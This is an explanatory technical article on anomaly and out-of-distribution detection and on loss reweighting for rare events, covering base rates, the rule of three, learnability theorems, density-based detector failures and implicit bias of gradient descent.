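# Anomaly detection and training methods that amplify rare events in machine learning

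## Rare inputs, unseen inputs and why averages hide them

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that differ markedly from what is normal for some purpose, such as a payment made with a stolen card or a cracked part on an assembly line. A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm tunes on a collection of examples, usually to perform well on average. Rare cases contribute little to an average, so a model can fail on them and still score well. To address this, engineers build detectors that flag unusual inputs, so that the system can decline to answer or call for help, and they change the training so that rare but important cases count for more.

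### Training on the average

Most training examples pair an input with the correct answer, its label. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is larger the worse the prediction is, and training searches for parameters that make the average of these numbers small. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write this average, the empirical risk, as

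R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, L the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ the input and label of example i out of n. If the examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will meet later, and there are enough of them, R approaches the average loss over that whole source. The guarantee covers the average. It covers no particular slice of the data.

If 100 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, a model that labels every payment "not fraud" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every fraud. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give the same example with a fraud rate of 0.2%, where a useless classifier is 99.8% accurate.

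Averaging hides rare events in the training loss as well as in the evaluation score. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a half-trained model has a loss of 0.01 on each legitimate payment and 5 on each fraud. The average loss is about 0.015. Halving the loss on legitimate payments lowers that average by 0.005, and so does reducing the loss on every fraud to zero. Both improvements therefore count equally when a model is trained on average loss, and the first may well be easier.

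The imbalance ratio here, common examples divided by rare ones, is 999. One remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each fraud by some factor (999 would make the two classes count equally). Another is resampling, which trains the model on frauds more often or on honest payments less often. It is less clear whether either method improves the finished model, and according to the MIT notes, reweighting often helps less than expected in practice.

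### Rare, absent and unlisted

"Rare" inputs fall into at least three groups, which call for different remedies. Some appear in the training data only a few times, as an overturned lorry would if it appeared in a dozen of the million street images used to train a driving system. Others are missing from the data but could have been anticipated. If the images were collected in Sweden, none would show a kangaroo on the road, though anyone asked to list animals on roads might have named it. The third group consists of inputs that nobody thought to list.

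Reweighting can help with the lorry but not with the kangaroo, because the training data contains no kangaroos to reweight. An engineer who has thought of kangaroos can collect pictures of them or simulate them. Engineers can't prepare specifically for the unlisted object, so they have to rely on a model that copes well with novelty or a detector that responds to departures from the normal in general.

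Research vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that work on open set recognition (classifying known categories while rejecting others) uses "unknown unknown classes" for every test category missing from the training set. The term therefore covers both the kangaroo and the unlisted object. Anyone deciding what data to collect needs to tell the two apart, even if detection may not require it.

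### Kinds of shift

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The sources can differ in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different, so P(x) changes, but the probability of a label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. The MIT notes give the example of a car trained in sunny San Francisco and deployed in snowy Boston. Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes for which the model has no label. For a model that sorts pictures into dogs and cats, a dog in a raincoat is covariate shift and a fox is semantic shift.

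*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift as independent, so an input can show both at once, like an unknown type of vehicle seen at night. Designers usually want a model to keep answering correctly under covariate shift, but it should abstain under semantic shift because it has no correct answer to give. Yang and colleagues point to medical imaging as an exception, since designers there may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training data.

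Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift broadly, as any change in P(y | x), including cases with no new class, such as investors paying more in 2023 than in 1975 for the same company earnings. Detection research mostly uses the term more narrowly, to mean the appearance of new classes, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does.

An anomaly is an input that differs markedly from what is normal for the task, whether or not its kind occurs in the training data. An albino animal in a wildlife dataset is an anomaly even though it is in-distribution. The fox is out-of-distribution but may look ordinary. What counts as normal also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, for which a plate of rice is an anomaly.

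### Scores and false alarms

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. Researchers mostly use two metrics to compare detectors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The anomaly scores higher in eight of the ten possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

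In OOD benchmarks, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. The name can confuse newcomers because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is a missed anomaly, whereas in security work it is a false alarm.

Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are anomalies, but the usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. Yet this detector is excellent by benchmark standards, with an FPR@95 of 5% and, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to catch the same anomalies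 while flagging only about one normal input in 10,500.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to computer security. It assumes a million log records a day, with two intrusions touching ten records each. If a detector catches every intrusive record, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% are at one in 1,000. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% has a much smaller effect, since 58% of alarms are still genuine at the stricter false-alarm rate. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does. He assumed the number of intrusions, but the conclusion holds as long as intrusions are rare.

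### What a clean record proves

Rarity also makes safety hard to demonstrate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which gives the exact formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small medical trials:

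p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For large N, this bound is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or 2.996/N, which gives the "rule of three" that the bound after N clean trials is about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for N above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million clean trials. A single failure in N trials raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

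RAND, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which is the distance at which 3/N equals that rate. The five areas on the safety dashboard of Waymo, a robotaxi operator, total about 221 million driverless miles through March 2026, which would be too few even without a fatal crash.

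The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, and strictly speaking a software update restarts the count. It is also an upper limit, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cautions that using 95% upper bounds in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. In drug regulation, for example, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that 3/N can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial participant had it.

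### The curse of rarity

Safety-critical events are so improbable that most available data contain very little information about them, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) wrote that the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the event becomes rarer.

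Averaging can hide rare events in the gradient, the list of pushes that determines which way training moves each parameter. Training estimates the gradient by averaging the pushes from a batch of examples. Suppose one example in 1,000 is a rare event, and each rare example pushes a certain parameter up by 1. Ordinary examples push it up or down by 1 with equal chance, so their pushes cancel on average. The true average push is then 0.001, while the noise from a single example is of size 1. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise to 1/√n, so it takes a million examples to bring the noise down to the size of the average push. Setting all the ordinary pushes to zero reduces that number to a thousand. If the event is ten times rarer, the two figures become 100 million and 10,000.

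The paper's theorem covers the general case. Let r be the event's rarity in powers of ten, so one in a million has r = 6. If ordinary examples contribute zero on average, and the squared size of a push does not depend on whether the example is rare, the variance of the full estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the estimate that keeps only the rare examples' pushes. This is the sense in which variance grows exponentially with rarity. It is exponential in r, and so proportional to one over the event's probability. The worked example perhaps shows this more clearly, because the noise stays constant while the signal shrinks.

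Liu and Feng say that the assumption about size is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, and that neither condition has to hold strictly. A more serious practical problem seems to be that somebody has to identify the informative examples. Crashes alone are too narrow a choice, and the preprint argues for including near-misses because a model also has to learn from successful avoidance. Filtering also doesn't remove the wait for rare events, since a thousand examples contain only one on average.

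Liu and Feng write that imbalance ratios in safety-critical perception for driving often exceed a million, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios under a thousand. In its dense reinforcement learning study, their group tried to close this gap by training on safety-critical states in simulation.

### Importance sampling

Another way to avoid the wait is to draw samples from a distribution in which the event is common and then correct for having done so. Let p be the real distribution, q the substitute, and h(x) the quantity to average. Then

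E_p[h(x)] = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) h(x) · p(x)/q(x) = E_q[h(x) · p(x)/q(x)]

The middle step, which multiplies and divides by q(x), is the whole proof. It requires only that q(x) is positive for every outcome that contributes to the original average.

Suppose a journey ends in a crash with probability 0.001, and a crash has a loss of 1,000 while a safe journey has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.999. If a simulator makes crashes happen half the time, we can correct for this by giving each crash the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each safe journey 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.998, which is again 1.999. Estimating the crash probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 real journeys, but only about 100 simulated ones.

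The method needs the ratio p/q for every sample. In long scenarios that ratio is a product of many factors, so a few samples can get enormous weights and the rest almost none. The Liu and Feng preprint cites work showing that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and gives this as the reason most such tests of driving systems use only short scenes with few other road users.

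Resampling during training often uses the first step of this method, drawing rare cases more often, but deliberately omits the correction. The model then minimises an average loss that gives rare cases more weight than their real-world frequency would.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof holds wherever its assumptions do, so the remaining question is whether they hold in a given case. Benchmark tests compare detectors on identical data. Because people choose the anomalies, a benchmark can include kinds missing from the training data but not kinds nobody thought of. Anomalies are also often far more common in benchmarks than in real use. In a controlled training experiment, researchers change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, which can establish cause and effect for the models and data tested. In one type, the removal experiment, they take the rare event out of the training data and measure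 what the model loses.

Simulation can produce any number of rare events, but its results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. Statistical extrapolation uses the pattern of measured failures to estimate how often unseen ones will occur, assuming that the pattern continues. Observing deployed systems doesn't require that assumption, and it is the only method that captures inputs nobody anticipated at their true rate. But it is slow because, as the rule of three shows, it takes many observations to establish that a failure is rare. When a deployed system improves, it is also often hard to tell which of many changes was responsible.

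## What can be proved about detecting inputs a model has never seen

Most detectors learn from normal data alone, with no examples of anomalies. Theorists have asked how well any such detector could perform. They compare it with the best possible detector for someone who knows both the normal and the anomalous distributions.

### The likelihood ratio

Let p_in(x) be the probability density of normal inputs at x (probability per unit of length, area or volume), p_out(x) the density of anomalies, and α the base rate of anomalies. At any given x, anomalies turn up in proportion to α·p_out(x) and normal inputs in proportion to (1 − α)·p_in(x). The rule that makes the fewest errors therefore flags x when anomalies are the more common of the two there, that is, when

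p_out(x) / p_in(x) > (1 − α)/α

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives this rule in an equivalent form. The left side is the likelihood ratio. Changing α, or treating a miss as worse than a false alarm, changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more anomalies.

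Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use an example in which normal inputs are single numbers drawn from N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies are drawn from N(2,1). The likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), rises with x, so the best test flags large values. Its AUROC is 0.92. If half of all inputs are anomalies, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is x = 1. If one in 1,000 inputs is an anomaly, that threshold rises to 4.45 and the detector catches only 0.7% of anomalies, because flagging more inputs would add more false alarms than it prevented misses. An engineer who considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms would move the threshold back to about 1.

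Now suppose the anomalous distribution is unknown. Normal data from N(0,1) are just as compatible with anomalies from N(−2,1), for which the best test flags small values. Flagging large values would then give an AUROC of 0.08, far worse than guessing. Flagging values far from zero in either direction gives 0.86 whether the anomalies come from N(2,1) or N(−2,1), and no score has a higher average across the two. Not knowing the anomalous distribution therefore lowers the AUROC by only 0.06 in this example, but a single number can be unusual in only two directions, while an image can be unusual in many more.

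A score can also fail completely. Suppose the anomalies follow the same bell curve as normal inputs, but with all the minus signs removed. Their distances from zero have the same distribution as those of normal inputs, so the compromise detector does no better than chance. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a general version of this result, which Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021. If many different inputs share the same score, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the normal one, so the detector flags inputs from it only as often as it flags normal inputs by mistake. The paper extends the proof to pairs of anomalous distributions that a single score can't tell apart. However, these constructions move probability among inputs that are individually ordinary, and even the likelihood ratio has an AUROC of only 0.75 in the minus-sign example.

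### A definition of success

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when normal data are enough to learn detection. They used the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm succeeds if its results approach the best achievable as the amount of data grows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, covers both the error rate and AUROC.

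The framework calls a normal distribution paired with an OOD distribution (and a share α) a domain. Someone specifies a set of possible domains and a family of possible detectors. An algorithm A receives n normal examples S from one domain D, without being told which, and outputs a detector. Detection is learnable if there is an algorithm for which

E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

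for every D in the set. R_D is the expected loss, which also counts normal inputs put in the wrong class, and inf_h R_D(h) is the lowest loss that any detector in the family achieves on D. This is a demanding standard in one respect, since the same ε(n) has to cover every domain. It is lenient in another, because it compares the algorithm with the best detector in the family and doesn't require that detector to be good.

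Fang and colleagues prove that if every domain is allowed, detection is unlearnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. For example, if normal data come from N(0,1) and anomalies from N(2,1), the best threshold is 1 for one value of α and 4.45 for another. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can output the best threshold for each. AUROC doesn't depend on α, so the proof for AUROC uses uncertainty about the anomalies instead. The best AUROC is 0.92 against either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). A single ranking that was best for both would also score 0.92 against an equal mixture of them, but the best possible score there is 0.86.

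Both arguments assume overlap, where some inputs could be either normal or anomalous. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that the argument about thresholds also requires α to be unknown, and that some sets of overlapping domains become learnable when α is fixed in advance. The case where normal inputs and anomalies never overlap is more hopeful, because a perfect detector exists.

### Anomalies in the gaps

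Even then, detection can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues proved this for families of detectors with finite VC dimension, a measure of a family's flexibility. In ordinary supervised classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. They conjectured that a similar guarantee would hold for OOD detection whenever the family contains a perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved the conjecture with a family of VC dimension 1, and showed that allowing every possible detector doesn't make detection learnable either.

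A simplified version of their argument compares two cases in which an algorithm receives 1,000 normal inputs. In the first, normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, they are spread the same way but avoid one interval a millionth wide, and every anomaly lands on a single point y inside it. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 inputs in the first case falls in that interval, so the algorithm almost always receives the same data in both cases and outputs the same detector.

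Let q be the probability that this detector accepts y. If the gap is real, the detector misses a share q of the anomalies, for an error rate of about αq. If there is no gap, y is a normal input, and the detector wrongly flags it with probability 1 − q. The gap could have been anywhere, so the same reasoning applies to every point, and the detector wrongly flags about 1 − q of all normal inputs, for an error rate of (1 − α)(1 − q). Raising q increases the first error rate and lowers the second. Both equal α(1 − α) when q = 1 − α, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below that.

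When anomalies are rare, this floor is close to the error rate of a detector that never flags anything. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, the floor is 0.99% and that detector's error rate is 1%.

Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors made from fully connected neural networks, the non-overlapping case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. When it is finite, an algorithm with enough data can accept the inputs that have already occurred and flag all others. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this guarantee has no practical value for them.

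### Assumptions that restore learnability

The gap argument works because nothing limits how small a gap can be or how tightly anomalies can be packed into it. Garov and Chaudhuri add such limits one at a time. They also relax the definition of success. Learnability is uniform if the number of examples needed for a given accuracy can be fixed in advance for every domain in the set. It is non-uniform if the algorithm always stops eventually with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. Their results all assume that normal inputs and anomalies never overlap:

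| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Anomalies lie more than a known distance τ from every normal input | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| Normal inputs, or anomalies, have a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the normal region also has a known maximum width |
| The normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
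| The normal region is convex and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

The positive results rely on accepting an input only if no anomaly distribution compatible with the data and the assumptions could have produced it. When the minimum distance τ between normal inputs and anomalies is known, this means accepting any input less than τ from a training example. No anomaly can be that close, and as training examples accumulate, the accepted region covers almost all normal inputs.

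The theorem can require a very large number of examples. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of 10^d balls in d dimensions, so about 100 in the plane and 10^100 in 100 dimensions. Real images probably occupy a much thinner set than the whole space, but the theorem doesn't assume so. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the required separation often exists in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. Using that representation would at least reduce d.

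Smoothness has a similar effect to distance. If the density of normal inputs satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, it can't jump, so it has to fall gradually to zero before the anomalies begin, and few normal inputs lie near the border. An algorithm can then estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough.

Knowing that the normal region is convex isn't enough for an algorithm to recognize most new normal inputs. If the region is convex, everything between training examples is normal, so the algorithm can safely accept the shape formed by stretching a band around them. But suppose nearly all normal inputs lie on the rim of a disc. The stretched shape touches the rim only at the training examples, so almost every new normal input falls outside it. Requiring normal inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because the rim has zero area and would therefore have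 zero probability.

Fang and colleagues assume instead that only finitely many normal distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each normal distribution, the family must contain a single detector that comes arbitrarily close to the lowest loss both on normal inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. They argue that this condition is realistic for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training data. The condition mostly restricts what anomalies may look like, which normal data can't reveal.

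### Low density as a warning sign

The most natural proposal is to estimate the density p_in(x) from normal data alone and flag inputs where it is low. A generative model, which is trained to produce new examples resembling its training data, often provides this estimate. Low density seems close to the meaning of "anomalous", and in the worked example, flagging low-density inputs gives the compromise detector with an AUROC of 0.86.

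Density, however, depends on the scale used to measure the data. Suppose payments are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many fall between £10 and £100 as between £1,000 and £10,000. Measured per pound, the density at £10 is 100 times the density at £1,000, so a detector based on density would rate the larger payment as much more suspicious. Measured on the logarithmic scale, the density is the same at both. In general, a change of coordinates multiplies the density at each point by a factor that can vary from point to point, so it can change which inputs rank as most suspicious.

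The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem because, as Li and colleagues note, a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Flagging low density is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test that assumes anomalies are spread evenly over the input space, and anomalies spread evenly in pounds are not spread evenly in log pounds.

In high-dimensional spaces, an anomaly can also have high density. If each point consists of 1,000 independent draws from N(0,1), the density is highest at the origin, about 10^217 times as high as at a typical sample. But samples almost always lie at a distance close to √1,000, or about 32, from the origin, because the region around the origin is so small that it contains almost no probability despite its high density. An input of all zeros would therefore almost certainly be an anomaly, but a density-based detector would rate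 it the most normal input possible.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihood to street photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN dataset, than to photographs of the kind they had trained on. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore rank the house numbers as more normal.

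Inputs that vary less than normal get higher likelihood even if the model is perfectly accurate. For example, if the 1,000 numbers vary half as much as normal, each point lies about half as far from the origin, and its density under the original model is about 10^163 times that of a typical normal point. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the models they tested seemed to capture low-level statistics and not what the pictures showed.

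They also mathematically analysed Glow, a normalising flow that turns images into simple noise through a series of reversible steps. If the noise density is log-concave, as the bell curve is, the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result would persist in versions of Glow that stretch or shrink volumes by the same factor everywhere. This holds whatever the parameters, so more training wouldn't fix it. They pointed to work that detected OOD inputs with other scores or modified training, and didn't claim that generative models are hopeless in general.

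### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues, who also criticise detectors built on classifiers, go further and show that improving the density model can make detection worse. In their one-dimensional example, the density model is N(μ,1), with μ adjustable. Setting μ = 0 matches the normal data exactly and gives the AUROC of 0.86. Moving μ to the left makes the model less accurate, but the inputs farthest from its centre are now the largest ones, which the likelihood ratio would also flag. The AUROC rises to 0.92 at μ = −1 and is theoretically best at μ = −∞, where the model's divergence from the normal data is infinite.

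The arithmetic is right, but shifting μ to the left assumes that anomalies will be large. If they come from N(−2,1) instead, the detector that scored best has an AUROC of only 0.08, while the accurate model still has 0.86. The example shows that information about anomalies can be more useful than an accurate model of normal data, but it gives no reason to prefer an inaccurate model when that information is missing.

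Three experiments with real images test the same idea. In the first, Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to compute internal features for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to these features, with one bell-shaped cluster per class, and used its density to detect images from other classes. Then they deliberately made the fit worse by making the clusters' estimated shape more spherical. The likelihood of the ImageNet data fell, but detection steadily improved. A sphere gives every direction in feature space equal weight, which may simply have suited these anomalies.

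They also trained RealNVP models, another type of normalising flow, of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as anomalies. The models with the lowest likelihoods on faces were poor detectors, but AUROC eventually declined as likelihood improved, so the model with the highest likelihood did not detect anomalies best.

The remaining experiment used a Diffusion Transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The anomaly score was the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score worked fairly well for detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on a collection of textures. The model often reconstructed these textures accurately after noise was added, even though it had never trained on them. A model that can restore unfamiliar images gives them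 low losses, so a detector that relies on high losses can miss them.

### Ratios and typical sets

One approach is to replace the unknown anomaly density in the likelihood ratio with a guess, using a second model that describes some general background of inputs. Dividing the background density by the density of normal inputs removes the dependence on coordinates and can cancel features common to both, such as smoothness. The test is optimal if anomalies follow the background distribution. If they don't, its performance depends on how closely they resemble it.

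Another reply is to test whether an input is typical, meaning that it falls where normal inputs are found, not just where their density is high. In the 1,000-number example, checking the distance from the origin catches the all-zero input. Li and colleagues object that someone has to choose what to check, since the all-zero input would pass a check of its average value. An input of 1,000 ones passes the distance check because it lies exactly √1,000 from the origin, even though its average is about 32 standard deviations too high.

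Checking both quantities would catch both inputs, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a detector that combines several statistics at different noise levels. Adding statistics can catch more anomalies, but unless the statistics together identify every input uniquely, the construction by Zhang and colleagues applies to the whole set just as it does to a single score. Formal definitions of a typical set don't determine which statistics to use either, because they usually rely on the density and so depend on the choice of coordinates, as the density does.

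Li and colleagues recommend modelling only a coarse description of the input that keeps the relevant differences. They imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that learns every breed will rate any dog as far more anomalous than any cat. The right description depends on which anomalies the user wants to find. A model of just "dog" and "cat" would be better for someone looking for other animals, but a vet looking for unusual breeds needs a model that distinguishes breeds.

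### Detectors for a stated class of anomalies

All these replies narrow the class of anomalies by specifying a background distribution, a set of statistics, a minimum distance or a coarse description. The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works for every class but leave open whether one can succeed within a narrower class, so Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms.

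The theorems also assume the worst case, in which an opponent picks the domain after studying the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that nobody picks benchmarks this way when testing detectors, and they suspect that average-case analysis would give more positive results. They also suggest analysing whole batches of unlabelled inputs, which could reveal the share of anomalies. They have not proved that average-case detection is generally possible, and they say that their theory does not yet explain why existing detectors do as well as they do.

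The worst case probably matters more when anomalies come from someone trying to evade the detector. A card thief may try small variations until a payment goes through, so even a narrow gap in the detector is useful to him. A kangaroo on the road isn't trying to evade a car's detector, but even then no theorem can establish that its picture lies at least τ from every normal road scene in the detector's representation, so this has to be measured with pictures of kangaroos.

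## What can be proved about giving rare examples more weight

Using a detector to pass unfamiliar inputs to a person doesn't make the model better at the rare cases in its training data, but changing the training might. Reweighting, the simplest change, provably works with unlimited data, but its effect can disappear in an overparameterised network, which has enough capacity to fit every training example.

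### The reweighted loss

Reweighting replaces the average training loss with

L_RW(f) = (1/n) Σ ω(yᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ω(y) is the weight of class y. The usual choice is ω(y) = 1/π_y, where π_y is the share of training examples in that class. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, give the classical argument for this choice. As the training set grows, L_RW approaches a sum over classes in which the frequencies cancel:

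Σ π_y · (1/π_y) · (average loss on class y) = Σ (average loss on class y)

Every class now counts equally, however rare. If the loss counts mistakes, minimising this sum maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. A model that never reports fraud scores 50% on this measure. Real training uses a smooth substitute for counting mistakes, so the full argument needs mild extra conditions.

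Weights clearly matter for a model that is too simple to get everything right. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line can't match the whole curve, so the weights determine where it is wrong.

### What large weights cost

Real training sets are finite, and large weights make averages over them noisier. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are frauds, and each fraud gets 99 times the weight of a legitimate payment. The two classes then have equal total weight, but half of the combined weight falls on just 100 examples. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the effective sample size, (Σω)²/Σω², which here is 396, so the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 396 payments.

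*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a bound on the test error of neural networks that includes the same penalty. One term of the bound is proportional to √((χ² + 1)/n), where χ² measures how far the target distribution is from the training distribution. If frauds and legitimate payments don't overlap, raising the frauds' share of the total weight from 1% to 50% makes χ² + 1 about 25. This increases the term as much as cutting the data from 10,000 payments to 396 would. The actual error may be well below the bound.

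Individual training steps also become more erratic. A random batch of 64 payments contains no fraud 53% of the time, and when a fraud does appear, its gradient is multiplied by 99. Resampling makes the steps steadier but repeats the same 100 frauds many times.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two ways to gain stability by accepting some bias. The first raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weight of 99 becomes 9.95 and the effective sample size rises from 396 to about 6,000, but frauds make up only 9% of the total weight. The second replaces the ratio of target to training probability, q/p, with q/((1 − λ)p + λq), which cannot exceed 1/λ.

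### An effect that fades

Byrd and Lipton tested whether weighting examples changes what a large network finally learns. They trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. Their 17 weightings ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured how often the networks classified images as dogs, using test photographs of cats, dogs and the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, as well as random noise.

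Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of "dog" answers, but by the end there was no clear relationship between them. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a cat or dog photograph, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out some of the randomness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

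Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels to make the true classes overlap, so that the ideal answers could depend on the weights. Without overlap, a photograph of a cat is a cat under any weighting. The network could still fit every training label, and the weights still had little effect on the final answers.

Byrd and Lipton also created an imbalance by removing photographs from one class, then gave the other class a proportionally lower weight to compensate. The networks still favoured the larger class, so the weights had failed to undo the effect of removing examples. They suggested that discarding common examples might be an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

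The effect of the example weights can take a long time to fade, however. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. Engineers usually train it on such a task for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its answers took over 100 epochs to settle. The example weights may therefore still affect a network trained for the usual time.

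### Why the weights stop mattering

For example, suppose legitimate payments lie at −1 on some scale and an equal number of frauds lie at +1. A classifier gives a payment at x the score a(x − c) and labels it fraud if the score is positive, so c is the boundary and a is the steepness of the score. A payment's margin m is its score, with the sign reversed for legitimate payments, and its loss is e^(−m). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is close to e^(−m) when m is large.

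If frauds have weight w, the boundary with the lowest loss for a given steepness is

c = −ln(w)/(2a)

With a weight of 99 and a steepness of 5, the boundary lies at −0.46, well towards the legitimate payments. With a steepness of 50, it lies at −0.046. Once the classifier gets every training example right, making it steeper lowers the loss, so gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the loss) keeps increasing the steepness, and the boundary moves back to the middle.

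Soudry and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). If a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a loss of this kind approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Xu and colleagues proved that bounded weights don't change this limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022) that a weight of 3 has the same effect as adding two copies of an example, and copies don't move the nearest examples.

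The maximum-margin boundary can lie too close to a rare class. Suppose a training set has 10,000 common and 100 rare examples, drawn from two bell curves of equal width that are far apart. The common example nearest the rare class is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from its own centre, while the rare example nearest the common class is only about 2.5 from its centre. The boundary halfway between these two examples is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations closer to the rare class than the midpoint between the centres is. Weighting the examples differently does not change this in the long run.

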